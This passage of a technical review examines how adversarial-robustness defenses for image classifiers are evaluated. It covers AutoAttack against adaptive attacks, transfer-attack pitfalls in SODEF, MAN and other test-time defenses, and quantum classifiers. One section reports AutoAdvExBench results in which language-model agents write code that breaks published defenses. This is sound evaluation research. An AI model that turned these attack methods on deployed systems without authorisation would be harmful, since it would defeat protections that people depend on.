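Across 47 models, Adaptive Auto Attack always gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, by an average of 0.1 points. It also won a 2021 competition with 1,681 teams. It used 10.4 times fewer forward passes, which compute the logits, than AutoAttack and 5.4 times fewer backward passes, which compute gradients. The paper's claim that it needs a tenth of the iterations is therefore true only of forward passes.

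Much of the saving comes from leaving out Square Attack. On one network with 65.88% robust accuracy, AutoAttack used 51.2 million forward passes and Adaptive Auto Attack used 4.5 million. Square Attack accounts for about 33 million of AutoAttack's passes, because it makes 5,000 queries for each of the roughly 6,600 surviving images. The saving was much smaller on the feature-scattering network, with 2.7 times fewer forward passes and 1.5 times fewer backward passes.

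All three methods have results for four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, which allows a direct comparison:

| Accuracy without an attack | AutoAttack | Yao and colleagues' search | AutoAE | Adaptive Auto Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89.48% | 62.80% | 62.79% | 62.79% | 62.70% |
| 88.25% | 60.04% | 60.01% | 60.00% | 59.98% |
| 89.36% | 59.64% | 59.56% | 59.18% | 59.53% |
| 89.69% | 59.53% | 59.51% | 59.38% | 59.42% |

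Only AutoAE's 59.18% stands out. The other two methods were tested on that network at ε = 0.031, slightly less than 8/255. If AutoAE used 8/255, the difference in ε could explain most of the gap. Apart from that figure, the four methods' results agree to within 0.15 points, so replacing AutoAttack on networks like these gains little except speed. The search is the only one of the three that made a large difference on unusual defenses, and it is the slowest.

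### Language models as attackers

Yao and colleagues' program can only combine parts people have given it, whereas a language model can read a defense's code and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models do this as agents that can run code and revise their work without human help.

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
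|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

An earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), describes the design in more detail. To find real defenses, they filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 211 distinct defenses with public code, then tried to run each one. Most would not run even after several hours of work, which left 51 working versions of defenses from 46 papers. The 24 exercises come from a Google course on testing robustness. They are also based on published defenses, but the course's creators rewrote the code to be as simple as possible.

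An agent can receive the defense's paper and code, a working example of how to run it, the limit ε and 1,000 images. It has to return altered versions of the images within the limit. The defense counts as broken if its accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the originals. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that works through four steps:

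1. Run the defense as a function that takes an image and returns class probabilities.
2. Make that function differentiable, so that it has gradients.
3. Try FGSM, the single-step attack, to check that the gradients are useful.
4. Extend this to PGD.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real defenses in the earlier version, completed the first step for 31 of the 51, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Half of its 40 failures came at the first step, before it had attacked anything. Many defenses process images with complicated code that is hard to convert into a single function. Old software was another obstacle. Sixteen of the defenses use the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and no model broke any of them. The agents kept calling functions that this version lacks.

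Messy code thus explains much of the gap between exercises and real defenses. The gap also exists because some real defenses work. The 51 real defenses include adversarially trained networks such as TRADES, which keep well over half their original accuracy under AutoAttack. No known attack would therefore count as breaking them, so the highest possible score on real defenses is below 100%. On four such networks, the agents' best attacks left between 57% and 62% accuracy, a little more than AutoAttack typically leaves. But on a k-WTA network, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced accuracy from 85% to 2%.

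Some of the defenses already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training. Having seen them probably didn't help much, since giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results. Giving it the defense's own paper didn't significantly improve them either, mostly because the agents got stuck before the description could be useful.

All these scores date from 2025. The project's collection of agent logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Since the main obstacles were ordinary programming problems, the scores probably understate what current agents can do. Work published in 2026 argues that new defenses should at minimum have to survive attack research run by agents. The 2020 claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated now looks too strong.

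### What a fixed test still offers

The result of an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's skill as well as the defense's strength. The designers of the thirteen defenses had mostly tried adaptive attacks themselves, yet Tramèr and colleagues measured much lower robustness on the same models. Using agents does not remove this problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises and 6 of the real defenses, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 exercises and 11 real defenses. If two papers used different agents, a reader could not tell whether one defense was stronger or had faced a weaker attacker.

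AutoAttack gives nearly the same result no matter who runs it, so researchers can compare figures from different papers. It also takes little computing and human effort. In Yao and colleagues' tests, it took between four minutes and 14 hours per model on a single graphics card, and nobody had to study the defense first. It leaves designers who want their defense to succeed less room to choose a weak attack, even by accident.

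The two kinds of test work best in sequence, with AutoAttack first. If AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of a non-random defense to a few percent, there is no need to design a stronger attack. If an adversarially trained network with no unusual parts keeps high accuracy under AutoAttack, the figure is probably close to what other attacks would find. High accuracy for a detector, a purifier or a new type of layer is much weaker evidence of robustness, so an adaptive attack is worth the effort in those cases.

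## Transfer from a base model to the defense built on it: SODEF

When a defense is built on top of an existing network, that network is an obvious surrogate for an attacker to use. In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Kang, Ding and colleagues added a layer called SODEF to a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES. They tested it with AutoAttack, both directly and by transfer, and reported that SODEF raised robust accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76% at ε = 8/255, and from 59.42% to 67.75% under the usual l2 limit.

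In 2022 Croce and colleagues retested SODEF on 1,000 images, making the adversarial examples on the TRADES network:

| Limit | TRADES network, AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred AutoAttack images | SODEF, transferred APGD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| l2, 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

SODEF looks at least seven points better than the network it is built on when tested with AutoAttack's images, but slightly worse with images from APGD, which is only one part of AutoAttack. The results differ because the two tests saved different images.

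### A layer that pulls features toward fixed points

The TRADES network turns each image into 640 numbers, called features, and its last layer turns the features into logits. Kang and colleagues froze everything before the last layer and inserted a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE). This treats the features z as a point that moves over time according to

dz/dt = f(z),

where f is a small trained network. The point starts at the image's features and moves for a time T = 5. The last layer then classifies its final position.

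Training is designed to place the features near stable equilibria, points where f is zero and toward which nearby points move. For example, with a single feature z, the rule dz/dt = −(z − 3) has a stable equilibrium at 3. By time 5, the feature's distance from 3 shrinks to e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, of its initial value. If an attack moves the feature from 3 to 3.4, the layer brings it back to about 3.003.

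With many features, an equilibrium is stable if all eigenvalues of the matrix of f's derivatives have negative real parts. Eigenvalues are slow to compute, so Kang and colleagues used a simpler condition that guarantees stability. Each diagonal entry of the matrix must be negative, and its absolute value must exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. In most other versions of SODEF, they also fixed the last layer so that the classes point in directions as far apart as possible, the same arrangement as the class centers in the Pang network.

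Stability only protects against small movements. Suppose another class has its equilibrium at 9, and every point above 6 moves toward it. If an attack pushes the feature from 3 to 6.1, the layer then moves it close to 9, which makes the wrong answer more definite. SODEF uses the frozen TRADES layers, so an image that moves the features a long way in the base network moves them just as far in SODEF, which makes the base network a good surrogate.

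### Why the measured accuracy has a floor

AutoAttack starts with a copy of the original images and replaces an image only when an attack fools the network. It returns the rest unchanged, including those the network misclassified from the start. This is harmless in direct use, where the tester only needs to count the errors, but in transfer use many of the "attacked" images are unmodified originals.

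By Kang and colleagues' figures, the TRADES network misclassifies about 145 of every 1,000 test images without an attack. AutoAttack makes the network misclassify another 318 and fails on the remaining 537, so the attack returns 318 altered images and 682 originals. If SODEF classifies those 537 correctly, as the base network does, its measured accuracy is at least 53.7%, even if it misclassifies all 318 altered images.

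SODEF might get a few of the 537 wrong, but there is still a floor. Let c_s be the surrogate's accuracy without an attack, r_s its robust accuracy, and c_t the target's accuracy without an attack. AutoAttack returns a share 1 − (c_s − r_s) of the images unaltered, and the target misclassifies at most 1 − c_t of all the originals. Its accuracy on the returned images is therefore at least

1 − (c_s − r_s) − (1 − c_t) = r_s + c_t − c_s.

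For SODEF this is 53.69 + 85.18 − 85.48 = 53.39%. The transfer test therefore could not have shown SODEF to be more than 0.3 points less robust than its base model. The APGD images reduced SODEF's accuracy to 52.2%, below that figure, so they probably included successful changes to images that AutoAttack would have returned unaltered.

The floor depends mostly on how robust the surrogate is. Two more examples come from *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which proposes a defense called MAN. MAN adds a second network that estimates how an attack has changed the predicted label and tries to reverse the change. The table is based on the assumption that all three tests used AutoAttack's default output.

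| Surrogate and target | Surrogate, no attack | Surrogate, AutoAttack | Images returned unaltered | Floor | Target's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES to SODEF | 85.48% | 53.69% | 68.2% | 53.4% | 60.9% |
| Adversarially trained network to MAN | 83.39% | 39.01% | 55.6% | 38.3% | 67.30% |
| Undefended network to MAN | 88.98% | 0.00% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 79.90% |

AutoAttack makes the undefended network misclassify every image it had classified correctly, so the floor disappears. But the test can still be weak. In the last row, MAN's second network had trained on attacks against the same undefended network, so it had learned to correct very similar changes. Mądry and colleagues' results also showed that attack images made on an undefended network tend to transfer poorly to adversarially trained ones.

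### Images that barely cross the boundary

The second problem affects the images that AutoAttack does alter. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it fools the surrogate, so later attacks don't increase the surrogate's confidence in the wrong answer. Some of the saved images, especially those made by FAB, lie only just past the surrogate's decision boundary, and they may not fool the target because its boundary is in a slightly different place.

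Suppose the target's margin (the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score) is always within 0.5 of the surrogate's. A negative margin means the input is misclassified.

| Image | Surrogate's margin | Target's possible margin | Can it fool the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.5 | No |
| Best failed attempt | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.8 | Sometimes |
| Success just past the boundary | −0.05 | −0.55 to 0.45 | Often |
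| Success pushed further | −1.5 | −2.0 to −1.0 | Always |

When an attack fails on the surrogate, AutoAttack returns the image in the first row, although the one in the second row is more likely to fool the target. When an attack succeeds, AutoAttack may return the image in the third row instead of the fourth.

Croce and colleagues measured the effect of the default output on another defense, Hedge Defense. Before classifying an image, Hedge Defense changes it in 20 small steps that raise the loss for all ten classes together, on the theory that this disturbs wrong answers more than right ones. They attacked the base network with APGD and tested the resulting images on the full defense. Its accuracy was 69.2% when they saved only successful images and 65.9% when they saved the highest-loss image for every input. The base network's robust accuracy was 63.0%.

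The same problem can make a stronger attack look weaker. Another defense in the study adjusts each image to satisfy a test of visual consistency. Its designers attacked the base network, transferred the images to the defense, and reported 67.79% accuracy under AutoAttack but 64.64% under 50 steps of PGD. As with DiffPure, AutoAttack's weaker result was a warning about the evaluation.

### How to run a transfer test

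Croce and colleagues' recommendations lead to the following procedure:

1. **Choose several surrogates.** Start with the base model, then add other robust networks. If the defense is slow or hard to differentiate, add a simplified copy of it.
2. **Attack every test image with several losses.** For SODEF, Croce and colleagues ran 100 steps of APGD with each of cross-entropy, the CW loss and targeted DLR, using three target classes for the last. Each run should continue after it fools the surrogate.
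3. **Save the image with the highest loss from every run,** even if the surrogate still classifies it correctly.
4. **Take the worst case for each image.** Count an image as robust only if the target classifies the original and all the saved versions correctly.
5. **Attack the target directly as well.** Use both white-box and black-box attacks and add their successes to those from transfer. Then compare the result with the base model's robust accuracy on the same images.

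Running AutoAttack's four attacks separately does not solve the problem, because the program saves images by the same rule in that mode. A tester can check for the problem by counting the saved images that differ from the originals. If the target is randomized, the fourth step would also count chance errors, so the tester should run each saved image several times.

A simplified copy of a defense can be a better surrogate than the base model. For Hedge Defense, Croce and colleagues made a copy with five defense steps instead of 20, and averaged four gradients at each attack step to reduce the noise from the defense's random starting point. Adversarial images made on this copy reduced the full defense's accuracy to 61.1%, compared with 65.9% for images made on the base network.

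The target-side comparison in the last step matters because a defense's high robust accuracy can come entirely from its base. The SODEF model on the RobustBench ranking was 65.02% accurate on transferred APGD images, and also counting AutoAttack's direct successes gave its best known figure of 64.20%. Both figures are good for CIFAR-10, but the base network had 66.56% robust accuracy without SODEF.

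### Six transfer attacks on three versions of SODEF

Kulkarni and Weng (2024) used a similar procedure in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* to test their own defense and three older ones, including SODEF. They ran three attacks directly on each defense and six on its base network, then took the worst case for each image. One of the attacks, RayS, uses only the predicted label to search for the direction of the nearest decision boundary.

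The table shows SODEF's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with three base networks. OAAT, DAJAT and TRADES-AWP are all forms of adversarial training.

| Attack | SODEF on OAAT | SODEF on DAJAT | SODEF on TRADES-AWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, direct | 59.05% | 64.11% | 64.46% |
| RayS, direct | 74.55% | 82.06% | 79.41% |
| APGD with EoT, direct | 62.55% | 65.09% | 66.57% |
| APGD, cross-entropy, transferred | 55.09% | 56.27% | 57.84% |
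| APGD, CW loss, transferred | 52.94% | 54.60% | 57.66% |
| APGD, targeted DLR, transferred | 57.80% | 57.42% | 60.30% |
| AutoAttack, transferred | 63.09% | 61.38% | 63.81% |
| RayS, transferred | 74.33% | 76.41% | 75.85% |
| APGD with EoT, transferred | 63.45% | 61.64% | 63.92% |
| Worst case over all nine | 50.67% | 52.95% | 56.05% |
| Base network, worst case | 51.01% | 52.45% | 56.12% |

In all three cases, SODEF's worst-case accuracy is within about half a point of its base network's, although it would appear to gain eight to twelve points if measured by AutoAttack alone. The most effective attack is transferred APGD with the CW loss, which lowers accuracy by at least six points more than the full AutoAttack does, whether direct or transferred.

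Adversarial images near the decision boundary also transferred poorly. Those from RayS lowered the OAAT network's accuracy by 23.5 points but SODEF's by only 5.9. Images from APGD with the CW loss lowered OAAT's accuracy by 28.5 points and SODEF's by 27.3.

Transferred APGD with EoT adds little because the base networks are not random, so every run that EoT averages gives the same gradient. Kulkarni and Weng say this attack keeps its failed attempts, but its results are so close to those of transferred AutoAttack that it may also have returned the original images when it failed.

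Their own defense first uses the base network to predict the class, then switches off the neurons that matter least for that class and classifies the image again. On the TRADES-AWP network, one version had 59.00% accuracy under direct AutoAttack, but its worst-case accuracy was 56.12%, the same as the base network's. An image that fools the base network also makes the defense keep the wrong neurons. Adding a little random noise to the image before the first prediction raised the worst-case accuracy to 57.46%. This small gain is less certain, because none of the surrogates included the noise.

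### When transfer beats a direct attack

An image that transfers successfully lies within ε of the original, so a direct attack could have found it. The direct attacker has all the information the transfer attacker has, plus the target's gradients. If the direct attack still does worse, its search must have failed. A small gap may only mean that it needed more steps or restarts, but a large one suggests gradient masking, where the target's gradients point the search in the wrong direction.

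Kang and colleagues had also found that transferred images lowered accuracy more than a direct attack did. They tested a version of SODEF without adversarial training, at a perturbation limit of 0.1. Its accuracy was 55.59% under direct PGD but 34% on PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-18. They suggested gradient masking as a possible reason, and pointed out that 34% was still higher than the accuracy of other neural ODE networks under direct attack.

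AutoAttack's results on the TRADES version gave further signs:

| Attack, l-infinity | TRADES network | With SODEF |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 56.08% | 70.90% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 53.70% | 64.15% |
| FAB, targeted | 54.18% | 82.92% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 62.21% |
| All four | 53.69% | 57.76% |

Square Attack is the weakest of the four attacks on the base network but the strongest on SODEF, where FAB breaks almost nothing. On SODEF, the four attacks together do 4.45 points better than the best one alone, compared with only 0.01 points on the base network, so they must be breaking rather different SODEF images.

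Extra computation also strengthens AutoAttack against SODEF more than it should. Kulkarni and Weng repeated AutoAttack on the DAJAT version with twice as many APGD steps and several restarts of each attack. SODEF's accuracy fell from 64.11% to 55.09%, while the base network's fell only from 52.50% to 52.45%.

The stability that SODEF aims for may cause the masking. In the example with one feature, the layer shrinks a small change to the feature by a factor of 150, so it shrinks the gradient by the same factor. With several features, changes in some directions shrink much faster than in others. The gradient then mainly reflects the directions in which changes shrink slowest near the current equilibrium, and gives little information about how to reach another class's equilibrium. Attacks on the base network avoid this problem because their gradients never pass through the layer.

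An experiment by Kang and colleagues on CIFAR-100 fits this explanation. They varied the time T in a version of SODEF without adversarial training and attacked it under the l2 limit of 0.5. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.33% at T = 6, 30.66% at T = 7 and 78.80% at T = 8, while accuracy without an attack stayed near 88%. This sudden rise looks more like a failure of the gradient attacks than a gain in robustness. Square Attack was too weak to show which it was, since at T = 1 it left accuracy at about 85%, while APGD left it at about 20%. A transfer attack would have been a better check, but Kang and colleagues ran theirs only on CIFAR-10.

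### When a direct attack beats transfer

MAN passes the same comparison. Zhou and colleagues tested it on adversarial examples made on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Its accuracy was 67.30% with AutoAttack and 70.13% with 40-step PGD, compared with 39.43% and 44.83% under direct attack. They cited the lower accuracy under direct attack as one of five signs that MAN does not mask its gradients. The others were that multi-step attacks were stronger than single-step ones, that larger perturbation limits lowered accuracy, that an effectively unlimited attack reduced accuracy to zero, and that 100,000 random changes per image found no errors that PGD had missed.

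The AutoAttack comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. If Zhou and colleagues used the default output, transferred AutoAttack could not have lowered accuracy below about 38.3%, which is only 1.1 points lower than the direct attack's result. MAN could therefore have failed this comparison by at most 1.1 points, though it could have passed by much more. The PGD comparison is more informative because PGD normally returns its final image whether or not it fooled the surrogate.

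Even a fair comparison can't prove that a defense is robust. The transfer attack may miss a weakness because the surrogate is too different from the target, whether or not the target masks its gradients. For example, the k-WTA network passed a transfer test, but an attack designed for it later reduced its accuracy to almost zero.

One of MAN's other results looks suspicious. An l2 attack by Carlini and Wagner reduced the accuracy of an ordinary adversarially trained network to 0.00%, but MAN's only to 43.17%. A robust network should not fall to zero under the stated limit of 0.5, so the attack probably had no effective limit. It should then have broken MAN too, and its failure suggests that it could not follow MAN's gradients. But this has little bearing on the main claim, since MAN's 39.43% under AutoAttack is only 0.42 points better than the ordinary network's result, which is less than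 the variation between training runs.

### Nine test-time defenses

Croce and colleagues studied nine defenses, including SODEF, that run an iterative calculation while classifying each image, either to clean up the image or to adjust the network. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where ε is 2/255. The cost column shows how many times longer each defense takes than its base network.

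| Defense | What it does | Cost | Reported | Retested | Base network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Moves features toward equilibria | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Hedge Defense | Raises the loss for all classes | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversary | Raises confidence in the first answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-Purifier | Makes the image look unattacked to a detector | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
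| Contrastive reversal | Restores visual consistency | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Closed-loop control | Corrects values inside the network | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Self-supervised purification | Makes answers agree across altered copies | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| ATLD | Makes the image look unattacked in one step | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| ADP | Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

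The first five defenses have adversarially trained base networks. None of them improved on its base, and four made it slightly worse. The last four started from networks with little or no robustness and added between 3.7 and 33.7 points. ADP's gain is the only large one, but its 33.7% is still well below what ordinary adversarial training achieves, at 176 times the cost. (Croce and colleagues had to train their own network for closed-loop control. Its accuracy was 34.5% under the designers' type of attack, not the published 50%.)

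Transfer was the best attack on some of these defenses but not on others. It worked perfectly on the anti-adversary defense, which increases the network's confidence in its initial prediction. This almost never changes the prediction, so an image that fools the base network fools the defense too. APGD images made on the base network reduced the accuracy of both to 63.7%, lower than the figures in the table, which come from RayS. Square Attack does poorly here because the defense makes the scores extremely confident almost everywhere. RayS uses only the predicted label, so it gave the same result with and without the defense.

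AID-Purifier shows the opposite pattern. Its accuracy was 56.0% on transferred images and 43.8% under a direct attack that skipped the purification step when computing gradients (BPDA). Testing by transfer alone would have suggested that it improved its base network's accuracy by almost seven points, when it made the network about five points worse.

For ATLD, the base network was a poor surrogate because it masks its gradients. ATLD's designers found that images from a different, adversarially trained network transferred better. Croce and colleagues attacked the defense directly with 100 restarts and reduced its accuracy from the reported 65.07% to 12.6%.

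### Transfer between separately trained networks

Transfer is harder between networks that share no parameters than between a base model and the defense built on it, which share most of theirs. To compare AutoAE's ensemble with AutoAttack, Liu and colleagues made adversarial examples on each of three robust CIFAR-10 networks and tested them on the other two. The networks were the one trained with unlabeled data and two that used different forms of adversarial training, LBGAT and MMA. The comparison also included Composite Adversarial Attack (CAA), which runs several attacks, each starting from the previous one's result.

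| Surrogate | Target | No attack | AutoAttack | CAA | AutoAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled data | LBGAT | 88.22% | 71.95% | 74.72% | 70.78% |
| Unlabeled data | MMA | 84.36% | 71.79% | 72.96% | 70.61% |
| LBGAT | Unlabeled data | 89.69% | 76.13% | 80.23% | 74.93% |
| LBGAT | MMA | 84.36% | 70.11% | 71.78% | 68.53% |
| MMA | Unlabeled data | 89.69% | 83.58% | 84.99% | 82.52% |
| MMA | LBGAT | 88.22% | 80.00% | 82.28% | 78.78% |

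AutoAE beat AutoAttack in all six cases, by 1.1 to 1.6 points. Its images must have transferred better, because the two ensembles did about equally well on the surrogate. On the network trained with unlabeled data, for example, their results differ by only 0.15 points. CAA's images transferred worst, even though CAA exactly matches AutoAE on that surrogate.

The choice of surrogate affected accuracy much more than the choice of ensemble. On the network trained with unlabeled data, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 76.13% with LBGAT as the surrogate and to 83.58% with MMA. Switching from AutoAttack to AutoAE lowered it by little more than one point with either surrogate. A tester with limited time would do better to try a second surrogate than a second ensemble.

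## Transfer from classical networks to quantum classifiers

Liu and colleagues' transfer test used only classical neural networks. *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale* (West, Erfani and colleagues, 2022) tested transfer between convolutional networks and classifiers designed for quantum computers. Adversarial images made on a convolutional network had little effect on the quantum classifiers, while those made on a quantum classifier fooled the convolutional networks. West and colleagues saw this as a possible quantum advantage in robustness. But a direct attack quickly reduced the quantum classifier's accuracy too, so the transfer results are more a sign of how different the two kinds of model are than of quantum robustness.

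### How a quantum variational classifier works

A quantum computer stores data in qubits. The state of n qubits is a list of 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, whose squared magnitudes add up to 1. West and colleagues scaled each image's pixel values to meet that condition and used them as amplitudes. Ten qubits can hold the 784 values of a handwritten digit image, and twelve can hold the 3,072 values of a small color photograph.

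The circuit then applies 200 or more layers. Each layer rotates every qubit by trained angles and links neighboring qubits with a fixed operation. Finally, the computer measures one qubit for each class. Each measurement gives +1 or −1, and the average over many runs is the score for that class. The classifier picks the class with the highest score.

All the layers together amount to multiplying the amplitudes by a single matrix U. The score of class k for an image x is therefore

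score_k(x) = xᵀ M_k x / xᵀx,  M_k = U†Z_kU,

where Z_k represents the measurement of qubit k. M_k is a fixed table of numbers once training ends. So the classifier multiplies pairs of pixel values, adds up the products with fixed weights, and divides by the sum of the squared pixel values. With ten or twelve qubits, an ordinary computer can do this easily, and West and colleagues simulated all their quantum classifiers that way.

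### Four data sets and two directions

The table shows accuracy without an attack. ConvNet is a convolutional network with about a million parameters, and ResNet-18 has about ten million. QVC200 and QVC500 are quantum variational classifiers with 200 and 500 layers and between 6,000 and 18,000 parameters.

| Data set | Task | ConvNet | ResNet-18 | QVC200 | QVC500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ten digits | 100.0% | 99.2% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
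| Fashion-MNIST | Ten types of clothing | 93.2% | 90.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR | Ship or truck | 94.4% | 84.0% | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Celeb-A | Black hair or not | 81.6% | 78.8% | 76.8% | 78.0% |

West and colleagues attacked 250 test images from each data set with PGD, FGSM and AutoAttack. They made one set of adversarial images against ConvNet and another against QVC200, then tested each set on the other models. The l-infinity limits went beyond ε = 0.2, or 51 brightness levels, which is more than six times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

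West and colleagues published the accuracies under attack as curves, without numerical values. PGD images made on ConvNet quickly lowered the accuracy of both ConvNet and ResNet-18, but QVC200 kept what the paper calls reasonable accuracy even above ε = 0.2. Images made on QVC200 quickly lowered QVC200's accuracy and also fooled both classical networks. These images transferred to QVC500 too, but less effectively than the ConvNet images transferred to ResNet-18.

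West and colleagues describe the AutoAttack results as very similar, with QVC200 again largely resisting the images from ConvNet. If they used AutoAttack's default output, the true asymmetry on MNIST may be larger than the curves show, because AutoAttack would have returned unaltered the 16.8% of digits that QVC200 misclassifies without an attack, and ConvNet classifies all of those correctly.

### AutoAttack on the two-class tasks

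AutoAttack could not have run unchanged on the CIFAR and Celeb-A tasks, because QVC200 produces only two scores there. The DLR loss needs at least three, and its targeted version needs at least four. West and colleagues must have left out an attack, replaced a loss or added dummy scores, but their paper does not mention any change. It is therefore unclear which version of AutoAttack produced the curves for these two data sets.

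Losing the DLR loss probably matters less here than it would with ten classes. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is

(1 − p_y)(∇z_w − ∇z_y),

where w is the wrong class. This points in the same direction as the gradient of the CW loss, so an l-infinity attack takes the same steps with either loss unless the factor 1 − p_y underflows. The quantum scores lie between −1 and 1. If they go straight into the softmax function, 1 − p_y cannot fall below about 0.12, and underflow is impossible. The classical networks have no such limit on their logits.

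### The explanation from features

West and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to what each model has learned. The changes that PGD made to fool ConvNet and ResNet-18 were fine patterns that mean nothing to a person. Those made to fool a quantum classifier were recognizable, such as filling the gap between the legs of a pair of pants, adding sleeves to a T-shirt, or lightening and darkening hair.

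On this account, the classical networks rely on subtle patterns that predict the class but are easy to disturb. The quantum classifiers make little use of those patterns, so disturbing them has little effect. But a change to the sleeves affects any classifier that classifies clothes. West and colleagues suggest that the quantum classifiers use "classically intractable features", which classical networks cannot find, so classical attacks cannot target them.

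The first part of the explanation is plausible, but it raises a doubt about the reverse direction. West and colleagues say that filling the gap in the pants would change the true label if the perturbation were strong enough. Some of the classical networks' errors at ε above 0.2 might therefore be reasonable responses to pictures whose true label has changed.

The classifiers West and colleagues tested are not "classically intractable". Each M_k has at most 4,096 rows and columns, and they computed the classifiers' gradients on ordinary computers. An attacker could do the same, or train a separate quantum classifier as the surrogate. An attacker might need a quantum computer to find adversarial examples for circuits too large to simulate, but that difficulty would not be evidence that none exist.

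### Why poor transfer is not robustness

Transfer can work in only one direction between two models that both fail under direct attack. Suppose, for example, that a convolutional network and a quantum classifier each have a margin of 0.5 on an image with 1,000 pixels. Moving a pixel by 1 changes the convolutional network's margin by 0.04 and the quantum classifier's by 0.01. Their gradients have the same sign at 600 pixels and opposite signs at 400.

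An FGSM attack with ε = 0.1 changes every pixel by 0.1. An attack computed on the convolutional network itself lowers that network's margin by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 4. If the attack is computed on the other model, 600 pixels lower the margin and 400 raise it, so the net drop is a fifth as large.

| Target | Original margin | After a direct attack | After a transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.5 | −3.5 | −0.3 |
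| Quantum classifier | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

Both models fail under direct attack, but only the convolutional network fails under attacks transferred from the other model. The gradients agree equally well in both directions, and the results differ because the convolutional network is more sensitive.

Direct attacks show that the quantum classifier in this example is somewhat more robust than the convolutional network, since they need ε = 0.05 to fool the quantum classifier and only 0.0125 to fool the network. The transfer results don't establish this. If the gradients had agreed at only 500 pixels, transfer would have failed in both directions and given no information about either model's sensitivity.

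Classical networks can produce the same pattern. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost almost no accuracy on adversarial images made on an ordinarily trained copy, but lost a great deal under direct attack. West and colleagues note that the perturbations for their quantum classifiers resemble those for adversarially trained networks. They also report that adversarially trained convolutional networks kept high accuracy on adversarial images made on QVC200, so the asymmetry depends on how they trained the classical model.

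West and colleagues acknowledge that their quantum classifiers are vulnerable to attacks from other quantum models, but they still propose a detector that reports an attack whenever a classical and a quantum network disagree. On Fashion-MNIST, ConvNet and QVC500 disagreed on 736 of 1,000 attacked images but also on 227 of 1,000 unaltered ones. An attacker who knew about the detector could generate adversarial images using the quantum classifier, since those often fool both models. On a two-class task, the detector would miss every image that fools both, because the two models would give the same wrong answer.

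### Other tests of transfer to quantum models

Two years earlier, *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Lu, Duan and Deng, 2020) reported a less favorable result for a quantum classifier that also used pixel values as amplitudes. The researchers reduced MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels and generated adversarial examples against two classical networks, lowering both networks' accuracy to 1% or less. The table shows the quantum classifier's accuracy on these adversarial examples. BIM is PGD without the random start, and MIM is BIM with momentum.

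| Attack | Made on a convolutional network | Made on a feedforward network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| BIM, 50 steps of 0.01 | 66.4% | 68.1% |
| FGSM, one step of 0.3 | 51.6% | 56.8% |
| MIM, 10 steps of 0.06 | 62.3% | 59.9% |

Examples made with MIM against the convolutional network lowered the quantum classifier's accuracy by 29.7 points, so Lu and colleagues estimate that about 29.7% of them transferred. They found this surprisingly high for such different models, whereas West and colleagues were surprised by how little transferred. The two results may be similar, because an accuracy of 50% to 70% under large changes could be described as either high or low transfer. By contrast, five BIM steps applied directly to a two-digit version of the classifier reduced its accuracy to zero.

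*Generating Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers* (2024) shows the difference between transfer and direct attack even more clearly. A universal perturbation is a single change that an attacker adds to every image. Perturbations made on classical classifiers did not transfer to quantum ones, but a method designed for quantum classifiers produced perturbations that fooled them at high rates.

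Researchers still describe poor transfer as robustness. In *A hardware efficient quantum residual neural network without post-selection* (2026), a quantum network was vulnerable to direct FGSM, but its accuracy hardly changed on FGSM images generated on a classical network. The paper calls this strong robustness in the black-box setting, but also gives a better explanation: the two models' decision boundaries do not align. The survey *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) likewise describes failed transfer as a "context-dependent quantum advantage in robustness".

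### Transfer depends on how the data enter the circuit

Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning*, tested whether West and colleagues' result holds for other quantum designs. They drew small images of four simple shapes made of bars and trained four models to near-perfect accuracy:

1. a convolutional network;
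2. a quantum classifier that uses pixel values as amplitudes, as in the earlier studies;
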